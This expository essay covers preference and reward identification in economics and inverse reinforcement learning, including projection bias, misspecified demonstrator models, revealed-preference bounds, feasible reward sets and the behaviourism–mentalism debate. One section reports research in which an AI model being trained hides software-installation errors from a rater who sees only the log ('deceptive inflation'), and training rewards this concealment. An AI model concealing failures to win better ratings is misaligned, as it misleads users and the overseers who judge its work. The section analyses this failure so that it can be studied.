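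Comparing welfare across states requires a further assumption. People value a meal differently when they are hungry and when they are full, and in either state they may wrongly expect to feel the same tomorrow, an error economists call projection bias. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people understand their preferences in their current state, and that some good, such as retirement savings, is worth the same in every state. If someone would give up £12 of savings for a large meal when hungry but only £5 when nearly full, the meal does more good when they are hungry. The savings play much the same role as anchor actions in dynamic choice, and a wrong assumption about their value would distort the comparison in a similar way.

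There is evidence for projection bias outside such examples. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a 2002 experiment by Giordano and colleagues in which people addicted to heroin put a price on a future dose of a substitute drug, with real money and real doses. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who needed one, although both groups were valuing a dose for the same future situation.

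A revealed mistake can have several explanations, and these may call for opposite advice. In Kőszegi and Rabin's example, a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic and would commit herself to that in advance, but she asks for the anaesthetic when labour begins. Her later choice is the better guide to her welfare if she had underestimated the pain, but her earlier choice is better if she knew how bad it would be and lacked self-control during labour. Data on whether women who have already given birth make the same wrong prediction could help to distinguish these explanations.

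Researchers can also ask people which of their choices were mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid participants to say which axioms of choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. Participants whose choices broke an axiom they had endorsed could reconsider, and many changed their choices to satisfy it. With this method, the chooser sets the standard of rationality, not the analyst. It can't fully remove Armstrong and Mindermann's worry, because people's judgements of their own values can depend on details as minor as question order.

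### A wrong model of the demonstrator

Reward learning usually relies on a simple model of how demonstrators behave. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked how wrong this model can be before the learned reward is wrong too. In their analysis, the learner has unlimited data but is mistaken about the rule that turns the demonstrator's rewards into behaviour. They count the learned reward as good enough if it has the same best policies as the true reward or, more strictly, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

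A learner that assumes perfect behaviour is very sensitive to error, because it has to treat every slip as intended. The Boltzmann-rational model of noisy choice tolerates at least moderate errors. For example, a learner that assumes half the true amount of noise will infer reward differences half as large as they should be, which doesn't change which policy is best. The maximum-entropy model falls between the two in its sensitivity to error.

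Under any of these models, a learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the wrong rewards. Suppose a demonstrator can have a prize worth 6 now or a prize worth 10 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later prize is worth 5 at the time of the choice, so the demonstrator usually takes the first. If the demonstrator's choices follow the softmax rule, the learner can infer from them that the two values differ by 1. A learner that knows the first prize is worth 6 but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the second is worth about 5.6, because 0.9 times 5.6 is about 5. This fits the demonstrator's choices perfectly. But if both prizes become available at once, the learner will recommend the one worth 6 over the one worth 10. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity somewhat surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor more or less arbitrarily.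 The models are equally sensitive to mistakes about the transition probabilities.

This analysis only classes two rewards as equivalent or not, so it doesn't show that a small error in the discount factor must cause a large loss. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the demonstrator led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them. They also cite Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who found that mistakes about which options a person is choosing from can be catastrophic. A learner makes this mistake if it assumes the diner rejected the pie when the diner had overlooked it.

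Researchers can improve the behavioural model by building in known human tendencies, such as impatience that is strongest for immediate rewards, or by learning the model from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, but found significant practical difficulties. An accurate model matters less if the goal is only to copy the demonstrator, since a wrong account of someone's motives can still produce a good imitation.

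### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater who sees only part of what happened may judge sensibly and still mislead the learner. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Deceives You*, give the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from a person who sees only the log. In their model, the rater forms a belief about what happened from what is visible, then follows the softmax rule using the average value of the possibilities. Standard methods treat the rater's answers as judgements of what really happened.

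Suppose a successful installation is worth 1, a failure with a visible error is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −0.5 because the user doesn't know to fix it. A rater who sees a clean log is 80 percent sure the installation succeeded, and so values it at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.7. The installation succeeds 60 percent of the time. The assistant could also print a long log that proves each success, but the time spent reading it subtracts 0.1 from the value of every installation.

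| Assistant's behaviour | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Hides errors | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Shows errors and always prints a long log | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training on the rater's judgements favours hiding errors, the worst of the three. If hiding were impossible, it would favour the long log, which is still worse than simply showing errors. Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation*, because the assistant makes the rater overestimate its work. They call the second *overjustification*, because the assistant does too much to correct an underestimate. They prove that when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, any policy that standard training favours over the truly best policy has at least one of these faults.

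A rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaved, including that it hides every error, would value a clean log at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.4, which is the true average. Lang and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a rater to know this much.

The learner can instead model what the rater believes. In the example, it would know that the 0.7 is an average, with weights of 0.8 on success and 0.2 on hidden failure. It still couldn't recover the two values, because a success worth 1 and a hidden failure worth −0.5 give 0.7, but so do a success worth 0.75 and a hidden failure worth 0.5. The second pair would make a hidden failure better than a visible one. If the rater also judges some of the long logs, and the learner knows the disutility of reading them, it can infer from those judgements that a success is worth 1 and then use the average to calculate the value of a hidden failure.

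Lang and colleagues work out in general how much ambiguity about the reward remains. In some of their examples it disappears, and the learner can tolerate small errors in its model of the rater's beliefs. In others, no number of comparisons removes it, and some rewards that fit the comparisons have best policies with arbitrarily large losses under the true reward. Showing raters more of what happened would supply the missing data. Where people can't observe or understand enough, Lang and colleagues suggest asking the AI system what it knows, but getting answers that a rater can trust is also an unsolved problem.

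## Bounds in place of point estimates, and decisions based on them

If a rater values a clean installation log at 0.7, that rating is consistent with many pairs of values for a success and a hidden failure. A learner can pick one pair by some rule, or keep all of them and work out what they imply. Economists have long used the second approach. Lewbel cites Elie Tamer's view that Ragnar Frisch gave the first example in 1934.

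In *Identification of income–leisure preferences and evaluation of income tax policy*, Manski (2014) uses a procedure he has applied in many areas of economics. He first reports what the data imply under weak assumptions, then adds stronger assumptions one at a time and shows how far each narrows the answer. Suppose a café asks 100 customers if they would come on Sundays, and 80 reply, 40 of them saying yes. Whatever the other 20 think, between 40 and 60 percent would come. If the café assumes that the people who didn't reply are no keener than those who did, the range is 40 to 50 percent. If it assumes that the two groups are equally keen, the answer is exactly 50 percent, but this assumption is the hardest to defend.

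### What two shopping trips imply about a third

Varian's *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982) showed how to forecast purchases without assuming a formula for utility or demand. Take the shopper who bought 6 kilos of rice and 2 of lentils when rice cost 1 pound a kilo and lentils cost 2, and 3 kilos of each when the prices were reversed. Both foods now cost 1 pound a kilo, and the shopper has 8 pounds to spend. The budget alone allows any amount of rice from 0 to 8 kilos.

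Suppose the shopper bought (7, 1). That basket would have cost 9 pounds on the first trip, when the shopper spent 10 on (6, 2), which reveals a strict preference for (6, 2). But (6, 2) now costs exactly 8 pounds, so choosing (7, 1) would reveal the opposite. The same contradiction arises for any amount of rice above 6 kilos.

Suppose the shopper bought (1, 7) at the current prices. On the second trip, the shopper spent 9 pounds on (3, 3) when (1, 7) would have cost the same, so (3, 3) is at least as good. But (3, 3) now costs only 6 pounds, so choosing (1, 7) for 8 pounds would reveal that (1, 7) is strictly better. This contradiction rules out buying 1 kilo of rice or less.

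The shopper will therefore buy more than 1 kilo of rice and at most 6, if the purchases are consistent. Two utility functions that fit the earlier trips give different predictions within this range. The smaller of r + 2l − 9 and 2r + l − 9 predicts 4 kilos, and the smaller of r + 2l − 5 and 2r + l − 9 predicts 6. Multiplying 2r + l − 9 by 59 in the first function lowers its prediction to 1.1 kilos, and the function still fits both trips.

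Despite this range, the shopper is definitely at least as well off as on the first trip, because (6, 2) is affordable again, and better off than on the second.

Further assumptions narrow the forecast:

| Assumption added | Kilos of rice |
|---|---|
| The shopper spends all 8 pounds | 0 to 8 |
| One utility function explains all three trips | More than 1, at most 6 |
| With more money, the shopper never buys less of either food | 3 to 6 |
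| At given prices, the shopper buys the foods in the same proportions whatever the budget | 4 to 6 |
| Utility has the CES form | 5.07 |

Economists call goods *normal* when they satisfy the third assumption. At the new prices, the shopper could buy (3, 3) with 6 pounds. Any other 6-pound bundle with less rice would have cost less than 9 pounds on the second trip, when the shopper preferred (3, 3). The shopper would therefore buy at least 3 kilos of rice with 6 pounds and, because rice is normal, at least 3 kilos with 8 pounds.

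Under the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) formula, a given percentage change in relative prices always has the same proportional effect on the ratio of the quantities bought. The ratio of rice to lentils was 3 on the first trip and 1 on the second, when the relative price of rice was four times as high. The new relative price is halfway between the other two in proportional terms, so the ratio should be √3, or about 1.73, which means 5.07 kilos of rice. The formula has two adjustable numbers and there are only two trips, so its perfect fit is very weak evidence for it.

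### Household demand in Britain

Household surveys usually cover people with many incomes but only a few sets of prices. Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2008), in *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses*, used British household data of this kind to bound how consumers would respond to price changes. They first estimated how purchases vary with income at each set of prices, then applied the revealed preference inequalities to those estimates.

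The shopper example shows why data on choices at different incomes help. The basket from the second trip costs only 6 of the 8 pounds at the new prices, so it gives a loose comparison. Suppose survey data show that the same shopper, with 12 pounds to spend at the second trip's prices, would have bought (4, 4). That basket costs exactly 8 pounds now, and any basket that costs 8 pounds now but contains less rice would have cost less than 12 pounds then. The forecast is therefore between 4 and 6 kilos of rice. This is the same range as under the assumption of fixed proportions, but it is now based on data instead of that assumption.

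Blundell and colleagues show that bounds constructed this way are the tightest the data can support without assuming a formula for demand. They allow responses to differ between richer and poorer households, and they measure how much tastes would have to shift to remove any violation of revealed preference in the estimates. Manski notes that they also obtained tighter bounds by assuming that all goods are normal, as in the third row of the table.

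A survey doesn't observe the same household at every income. Using a richer household's purchases to infer what a poorer one would buy with more money assumes that their tastes are alike in the relevant ways.

### Work and income tax

A higher tax on earnings gives people a reason to work less, because an extra hour of work pays less, and a reason to work more, because they are poorer. Economic theory alone doesn't predict which effect is larger, or even that the same one is larger for everybody.

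Manski found that recent studies largely agree that higher taxes reduce work, and he suspects that some of this agreement comes from the assumptions in their models. The models usually assume that hours always move in one direction as take-home pay rises, and that everyone in a broad group responds alike. He also points out that some prominent economists in the 1920s asserted that higher taxes increase work.

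He begins by assuming only that people prefer more income and more leisure. Suppose a government taxes income at 15 percent up to $50,000 and 25 percent above that, and is considering a flat rate of 20 percent. Someone who earns $100,000 pays $20,000 either way. Higher earners would pay less under the flat tax and lower earners would pay more.

A consultant who could earn $150,000 by working full time earns at least $100,000 if she works at least two thirds of the time. If she does so now, she would still work at least two thirds of the time under the flat tax. Shorter hours would leave her with less money than they would today, and she has already turned them down, while her present hours would leave her with at least as much as before. If she now works half the time, her choice doesn't let us predict her hours under the flat tax. We also can't predict the hours of anyone who couldn't earn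 $100,000 even by working full time, although the flat tax would make such a person worse off.

To see what stronger assumptions add, Manski simulated a population with wages roughly like those of American men in 2011. Each person can work full time, three quarters of the time, half the time or not at all. The current tax is 20 percent up to $100,000 and 30 percent above that, and the proposed tax is a flat 25 percent. Revenue per person is $7,652 under the current tax and would be $9,211 under the new one. An analyst who sees wages and current hours, but not preferences, would reach these conclusions about the new revenue:

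| Information and assumptions | Revenue per person |
|---|---|
| Wages only | $0 to $18,969 |
| Current hours, and people prefer more income and leisure | $593 to $18,969 |
| Each of two broad wage groups has a single distribution of preferences | $3,744 to $14,149 |
| Everyone's utility has the CES form | $6,883 to $10,444 |
| Everyone in a wage group has the same elasticity of substitution | No preferences fit |

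The second row is hardly better than the first because its assumption restricts only people who now earn at least $200,000, about 1 percent of this population. The third row assumes that people with different wages have the same mix of preferences. This helps because people with different wages face different options, so the choices of people who could earn $100,000 are evidence about what people who could earn $150,000 would do in other circumstances. Manski listed every preference order consistent with "more is better" (7,654 of them in the lower wage group), then searched among the mixtures that reproduce current behaviour for those that give the lowest and highest revenue.

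Even under the CES assumption, the reform could raise or lower revenue, because the current $7,652 lies inside the range. The last assumption would normally produce a precise estimate, but here the data reject it, correctly, because Manski gave the simulated people different elasticities. An analyst who fitted the model with an error term could easily have missed this and reported a single number.

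### Whether wide bounds are useless

A forecast of $593 to $18,969 is of little use to a finance minister. For the lower end to occur, about 99 percent of the population would have to be out of work after a modest change in tax rates, which nobody expects. Bounds like these can seem to give absurd possibilities as much weight as likely ones.

Manski replies that researchers usually adopt strong assumptions because they want a tractable model and a single answer, and often lack evidence for those assumptions. A narrow range is valuable only if the assumptions behind it are true. If the minister were given only a precise number, she would have no warning that another reasonable model gives a different one.

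The best answer to the complaint about absurd possibilities is to state the belief that makes them absurd. A calculation from the figures in Manski's simulation shows that assuming nobody who works now would stop altogether raises the lower bound from $593 to about $7,200, which is above the lower bound from the CES formula. Assuming that nobody now out of work would start reduces the upper bound to about $14,000. These assumptions are much easier to discuss than an elasticity, and there is evidence about them. One review that Manski quotes found that taxes and benefits strongly affect whether people work at all, especially women and mothers, so the assumptions would be harder to defend for women than for men.

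Wide bounds can also direct research towards the data that would narrow them. Manski suggests observing the same people under several tax schedules, randomising the schedules, or asking people what they would do in hypothetical situations. He gives caveats for each method. For example, states may choose taxes that suit their residents' preferences, and people may misjudge what they would do.

A government has to set some tax while it waits for better data. The bounds describe what could happen under each policy, but they don't determine which policy to choose.

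### Sets of rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning has a version of this approach, the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal. For the household robot with the locked garden door, the set includes every reward function that assigns the kitchen at least as high a value as the hall, whatever value it assigns the garden.

In larger problems the learner has to estimate this set from samples of the demonstrator's behaviour and of where actions lead. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many samples this takes. For tasks that last H steps, with S states and A actions, the number needed in the hardest cases grows in proportion to

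H³SA (log(1/δ) + S) / ε²

where ε is the permitted error in the estimated set and δ is the permitted chance of a larger error. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples. When there are many states, doubling their number also takes nearly four times as many. No algorithm can do substantially better in general, and a simple one that samples every state and action equally often does almost as well as the limit allows. David Lindner and colleagues had studied a related problem in 2022, in which the learner must explore an unfamiliar environment and decide where to look next.

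These guarantees deal with sampling limits. More samples bring the estimate closer to the true feasible set but don't make that set any smaller.

The feasible set also has a sharp boundary, which *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) criticises. Suppose a diner values a muffin at 1, cake at 0.99 and soup at 0, and always takes the muffin. One candidate reward swaps the values of the muffin and the cake, and another assigns 1 to soup and 0 to the other two. The first is nearly right and the second is badly wrong, but the feasible set excludes both because neither makes the muffin the best choice.

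Lazzati and Mutti (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, replace the boundary with a degree of fit. For each candidate reward, they measure how far the demonstrator's total falls short of the best possible total. The shortfall is 0.01 for the first candidate and 1 for the second. Using this measure, they give efficient algorithms for much larger problems than was possible with the feasible set. The measure doesn't reduce the ambiguity among rewards that fit perfectly. A reward that gives the muffin 1, soup 0.99 and cake 0 has no shortfall, although it is badly wrong about what the diner would want if the muffins ran out.

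### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

The newest work on feasible sets drops the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that the learner sees several people and knows an upper limit on how far each one falls short of the best possible result. The feasible set contains the rewards under which nobody's shortfall exceeds their limit, so adding a person can shrink the set but can't enlarge it.

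The method can work even if every demonstrator is poor, as long as their strengths differ enough. In one experiment, agents crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the optimum under the learned reward, where 0 is ideal. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With a maximum-entropy method, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and nearly all of them ignored any given portal.

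They also trained a language model on arithmetic tasks with five demonstrators, each of whom could use one of five tools correctly. The trained model scored the correct response above a nearly correct one 64 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 percent with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 percent, below the 50 percent expected by chance.

The method depends heavily on the limits set on people's shortfalls. If a developer underestimates how far a demonstrator falls short, the method may exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues admit that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking the results. This is a reasonable way to tune a system, but it gives up the guarantee that the true reward is in the set.

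The set can still contain useless rewards, such as one that gives every step the same value. Kim and colleagues therefore select the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a deliberately poor policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) instead selects a reward at the centre of the set. Both methods produce a single reward, so the selection rule determines how the system behaves wherever the candidate rewards differ.

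### Choosing a policy when the rewards disagree

In the demonstrator's own environment, the learner can copy an optimal demonstrator, because that policy is optimal under every reward in the feasible set. The differences among these rewards matter when the learner has to act in a new environment or has not seen optimal behaviour.

Suppose two rewards fit the demonstrations, and a robot in a new house can follow policy *a* or policy *b*:

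| | First reward | Second reward | Second reward × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy *a* | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Policy *b* | 3 | 3 | 30 |

Manski recommends first discarding any policy that does worse than some other policy under every reward that could be the true one. This would rule out a policy that scored 2 under the first reward and 1 under the second, because *a* scores higher under both. It doesn't rule out *a* or *b*, so the robot needs a further rule.

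Maximin chooses the policy with the highest worst-case score. With the original rewards, the worst score is 2 for *a* and 3 for *b*, so maximin picks *b*. It would still pick *b* if *a* scored 1,000 under the first reward, a choice that is hard to justify unless the second reward is very likely or a low score would be a disaster.

Minimax regret ranks policies by the most the robot could lose by choosing wrongly. A policy's regret under a reward is the gap between its score and the best available score. The largest regret is 1 for *a*, under the second reward, and 7 for *b*, under the first, so minimax regret picks *a*. This rule is odd in its own way, because adding a policy can change the choice even when the new policy isn't chosen. If a third policy scored 0 under the first reward and 12 under the second, the largest regrets would be 10 for *a*, 9 for *b* and 10 for the third policy,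 so the rule would pick *b*.

Multiplying the second reward by 10 reverses the choices of both rules, even though that reward still ranks the policies, and every gamble between them, in the same order. Neither a preference order nor choices under risk could therefore rule out the change. The worst scores become 10 for *a* and 3 for *b*, so maximin switches to *a*. The largest regrets become 10 for *a* and 7 for *b*, so minimax regret switches to *b*.

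The zero point matters for maximin too. Adding 8 to both scores under the original second reward makes them 10 and 11, and maximin again switches to *a*. Minimax regret doesn't change, because regret depends only on differences between policies. Both rules therefore need a common unit for the rewards, and maximin also needs a common zero. Potential shaping can change maximin's choice in the same way, because it adds the same amount to the total of every policy that starts from a given state.

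### What could fix a common scale

If a reward fits optimal behaviour, so does every positive multiple of it, and the feasible set contains them all. If a policy has any regret under one reward in the set, its regret under the multiples of that reward has no upper limit, so minimax regret can't compare two such policies. A learner must restrict the scale of the rewards before it can use minimax regret.

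Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all combinations of state and action. They need to fix the scale somehow to state how imperfect a demonstrator is, since dividing every reward by 100 would make any shortfall look small. But under this rule, someone who values only one combination gets a reward of 1 for it, while someone who values a hundred equally gets 0.01 for each. The rule therefore treats the first person as having more at stake in each step, for no obvious reason.

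Another convention scores the worst available policy 0 and the best 1 under every reward. In the example, *a* would then score 1 and 0, and *b* would score 0 and 1, so both rules would rank *a* and *b* equally. This convention assumes that the same amount is at stake under each reward, just as it assumes the same amount is at stake for each person when it is applied to different people's utilities.

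An outcome with a known value would be a better way to put the two rewards in a common unit. Suppose the robot's owner would pay 7 pounds to get *a* instead of *b* if the first reward is right, and 1 pound to get *b* instead of *a* if the second is right. If a pound is worth the same to the owner in both cases, the original scores are already in comparable units, and multiplying only the second reward by 10 would be a mistake. The noise in softmax choices can also provide a common unit, but only if the person would be equally noisy under both rewards.

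Manski notes the same requirement in tax policy, where a planner who wants to add up people's welfare has to choose a cardinal scale for each person's utility. This choice affects the ranking of policies even when everyone has the same known preferences, and it matters more when preferences differ and the planner knows only part of their distribution. Two sets of preferences can also predict identical working hours but imply different welfare, so data may be enough to forecast tax revenue but not to choose the tax.

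### Averaging over the rewards

A Bayesian learner assigns each reward a probability and chooses the policy with the highest average score. If the original two rewards are equally likely, *a* averages 6 and *b* averages 3, so the learner picks *a*. More generally, it picks *a* whenever the first reward has a probability above one eighth. Maximin and minimax regret use only the extremes and not these probabilities, which is a serious drawback when there is good evidence for them. For example, neither rule would use surveys of similar homes showing that 95 percent of owners want the robot in the kitchen and 5 percent want it in the garden.

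Probabilities can also show when a robot should ask its owner a question. Suppose the kitchen is worth 1 per step and the garden is equally likely to be worth 0 or 5. A robot that must choose without asking should go to the garden, for an average of 2.5. If it could first ask what the garden is worth, it would choose each room half the time, for an average of 3. The answer is therefore worth up to 0.5 per step, and the robot should ask if the question reduces the owner's reward by less than that.

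These calculations depend on probabilities that the demonstrations may not have changed. Data change the odds between two rewards only if the rewards predict different data. A robot that has watched a thousand days in the locked house has the same odds for "garden 0" and "garden 5" as on the first day, because both rewards predicted the same behavior. If its designer had initially assumed that every garden reward between −5 and 5 was equally likely, the average would still be 0 and the robot would stay in the kitchen. The robot could truthfully report that it had learned from a thousand days of data, but its decision to stay would come from the designer's assumption.

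Averaging can make this hard to notice. A policy's total is a sum of rewards, so its average score over many rewards equals its score under the average reward. Once the probabilities are fixed, the learner behaves as if the average were the only possible reward. Choosing the centre of a feasible set means averaging with equal weight on every part of the set, and what counts as equal weight depends on how the designer chose to measure and limit the rewards. A developer can make the assumption visible by reporting how the choice changes with the probabilities, for example by giving the one-eighth threshold for *a*.

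The missing scale affects averaging too. If the second reward is multiplied by 10 and the two rewards are equally likely, *a* averages 15 and *b* averages 16.5, so the Bayesian learner also reverses its choice. Multiplying a reward by 10 has the same effect on the choice as multiplying its odds by 10. Similarly, Nadia's bets on the rain could not separate how likely rain was from how much she valued money in it. Equal probabilities therefore don't determine which policy to choose unless it is also specified how the two rewards' units compare.

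## How economists interpret the limits, and whether the reading carries over to rewards

A robot needs a common scale to choose between two candidate rewards, but there may be no correct scale. Economists have long disagreed about a similar case, in which even unlimited data on choices fit two utility functions equally well. Some say that nothing is missing, because utility only describes choices. Others take preferences to be states of mind, which choices may reveal incompletely. Economists who estimate models of behaviour usually proceed as if there were true payoffs that better data might uncover.

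### Utility as a description of choice

In his 1938 paper, Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" from the theory of the consumer. Readers long took this as behaviourism, the view that preferences and utilities are only ways of describing behaviour. Guala (2019) notes in *Preferences* that some scholars now doubt Samuelson was ever a committed behaviourist.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict version of the view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, break their position into three claims: only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory, and a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something. The second claim implies that an unidentified quantity has no true value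 to find. If it is right, the utility functions √x and x² are two ways of writing the same theory of how someone chooses among sure amounts of money.

Economists often don't need to identify a unique utility function. Someone forecasting the effect of a sugar tax, for example, wants to know what people will buy at the new prices. If two utility functions predict the same purchases at all prices and incomes, the forecaster doesn't need to know which one is "really" the shopper's.

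Behaviourists about preference can accept that people have minds. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) describes an economist who tells a waiter that she prefers red wine and means her opinion of the wine. At work, she can use "preference" as a technical term for a pattern of choices. Beck reports that the philosopher Johanna Thoma sees advantages in this technical usage. It lets economists stay neutral about how the mind reaches decisions, keep economics separate from psychology, and apply one theory to agents that decide in very different ways. A purchasing committee has no cravings, for instance, but its choices can satisfy GARP just as a shopper's can.

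Critics object that preferences could then never explain a choice. "She took the tea because she prefers tea" would mean only that she took the tea because she takes tea. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation can work by bringing many facts under a few patterns, without citing a cause. If one simple utility function fits ten years of a household's spending on bread, fuel and holidays, it shows that thousands of purchases follow one pattern. This is a good answer for large sets of choices, but it doesn't identify what caused a particular choice, such as the household's purchase of a caravan.

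### Preferences as states of mind

The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that preferences are total comparative evaluations, meaning that a person ranks the options by everything they consider relevant. In his account, this ranking causes the person's choice, together with their beliefs and the limits on what they can do. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable".

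Dietrich and List defend a similar view, called mentalism, by separating the evidence for a theory from what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Likewise, an economist could use only choices as evidence and still have a theory about minds. Dietrich and List add that scientists normally treat whatever their best theories require as real, at least provisionally, as physicists do with electrons. Nearly every theory of individual choice contains something that functions as a preference or a belief, so economists who accept these theories should accept that preferences are real.

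The argument does not cover theories we have independent reasons to doubt, and economists have some reason to doubt theirs. More than three quarters of the Dutch participants in Choi and colleagues' experiment violated GARP at least once, so most of them cannot have followed a complete and consistent ranking exactly. Dietrich and List reply that a theory can simplify a mental state, as a geologist's model simplifies a volcano. That reply is reasonable for people who make occasional slips, but less convincing for someone whose choices reverse whenever the layout of the screen changes.

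Their argument also doesn't imply that every number in a utility function is real. Dietrich and List define a theory's commitments as only what all its admissible models have in common. A theory of shopping admits √x, x² and every other increasing function, which share only the ranking. A mentalist can therefore believe the ranking is real and treat the spacing of the numbers as a convention.

Mentalists often appeal to cases in which several motives explain the same choices. Dietrich and List discuss Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple if the large one is gone. No ranking of the three apples fits both choices. The guest may be following a rule against taking the biggest, or may want the host's approval. Both motives predict the same choices, but Dietrich and List argue that there can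 still be a fact about which one the guest has.

A behaviourist can agree that wanting approval and following a rule explain the guest's choices at the table equally well. But if the host leaves the room, a guest who wants approval may take the large apple, while one who follows the rule will not. The example is a good argument against treating one set of data as the whole truth about someone, but it doesn't show that preferences are more than patterns in possible choices.

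Beck's argument from causes goes further. Suppose Maya picks coffee over tea, and also picks a coin toss that might win her a coffee over one that might win her a tea. If someone knocked her hand so that she picked up the tea, she would still choose the toss for coffee. Beck concludes that the first choice doesn't cause the second, and that something behind both explains why they agree. Describing the pattern of choices doesn't explain it, although a behaviourist might object that a knocked hand isn't a choice, or that a preference is the whole pattern and not any single choice.

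Guala proposes a position between behaviourism and mentalism, in which preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs. A wine glass and a biscuit are both fragile before anyone drops them, though they break for different physical reasons. Similarly, a person and a committee can both be disposed to choose the cheaper supplier but reach that choice by different processes. A disposition also covers choices that nobody has yet offered, so two utility functions that fit all the past data describe different dispositions if they predict different choices in some new situation.

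### True payoffs in applied work

Economists in the tradition of Rust's study of bus engines seldom need to enter this debate. They write down a model with unknown payoffs and ask which of those payoffs the data determine. Lewbel's definition of the identified set takes the same approach, starting with a true value of the parameter. An unidentified payoff then has a true value that these data don't determine.

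This way of thinking is useful because it encourages people to look for better data. An economist who can't separate the cost of replacing an engine from the benefit of having a new one might look for a second bus company with different routes, or ask to see the repair invoices. An economist who had decided that the missing payoff was meaningless would have no reason to look for more data.

An economist doesn't have to say what a true payoff is. For a bus company, it may partly be money in the accounts. For someone who reads fiction in instalments, the payoff from one more chapter might be an experience or only a disposition to continue, and financial records don't show it. In both cases, the analyst assumes that a true payoff exists before estimating anything. The same procedure can still produce an estimate if readers have no stable tastes.

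### Whether choices reveal preferences without beliefs

Guala gives an example of why beliefs matter. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but wrongly thinks Vesuvio is closed, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli, knows both are open, and goes there too. An observer who sees only where they eat can't tell that they have opposite preferences.

The observer could try to infer their beliefs from other behaviour, but that requires knowing something about their preferences. We couldn't distinguish Nadia's beliefs about rain from Owen's because of the same circularity.

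Thoma (2020) replies in *In defence of revealed preference theory* that the description of the options should include the chooser's beliefs. Tony thought he had one restaurant to choose from, and Vincent thought he had two, so they didn't make the same choice. Preferences can still be patterns of choice, as long as the economist describes the options as the chooser saw them. Thoma accepts that this is a limited form of mentalism, which concerns only beliefs.

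Beck doubts that economists can describe patterns of choice without relying on what people care about. Suppose a woman drinks coffee on most mornings but tea before an important meeting, because coffee makes her nervous. To find a consistent pattern, the economist has to include the meeting in the description of her options but can leave out the colour of the cup. Thoma's rule is to include a feature if believing it is present would change the woman's choice. Beck replies that these are the features she cares about, so the rule still relies on her preferences.

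This objection is only partly convincing. Without a theory of her motives, an experimenter could change the cup on some days and move the meeting on others, then see which change affected her choice. But the experimenter would still need to know that she had noticed the cup and remembered the meeting. Thoma can therefore keep a behavioural account of preference, but not the older hope of doing economics without referring to minds.

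Tony's preference is unidentified on any of these views, because one more piece of information would change what he does. If a friend tells him that Vesuvio is open, he will go there.

### Evidence other than choice

Gul and Pesendorfer allow that evidence other than choices can inspire a theory, but they think such evidence becomes irrelevant once economists have worked out which choices the theory predicts. Schipper (2010) argues in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?* that standard economics already relies on evidence other than choices.

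Schipper imagines a sealed box that selects *x* when offered *x* or *y*. If being better off just means getting what one would choose, the box is better off with *x*. Then someone opens it and finds a machine. Most economists assessing a policy would count a person's welfare but not the machine's. Choices can't show whether the box holds a person or a machine, because for any finite list of menus, a programmer could store the person's choices in a table and have the machine look up each answer. Economists who count only the person must therefore know something besides the choices.

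To show how odd the alternative would be, Schipper takes Gul and Pesendorfer's description of someone who avoids restaurants that serve hamburgers for fear of temptation, and replaces every mention of the person with "machine". In the rewritten passage, a machine eats salad, craves hamburgers and exercises self-control.

Some economists might be willing to count machines that choose consistently. Schipper proves that no general procedure can identify those machines. For any computer program, one can build a machine that first runs the program and then, if the program finishes, makes consistent choices. Anyone who could always tell whether such a machine is consistent could also tell whether any program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. A deadline removes the problem, since one can then offer the machine every menu and wait. But Schipper points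 out that the theory of choice doesn't specify how long the deadline should be.

The sealed box is a better argument than the theorem, which depends on machines that may never produce an output. The sealed box shows that economists use evidence other than choices to decide whose choices count towards welfare, but not that they need such evidence to predict choices. A lookup table that matched a person's choice from every menu would predict perfectly without it.

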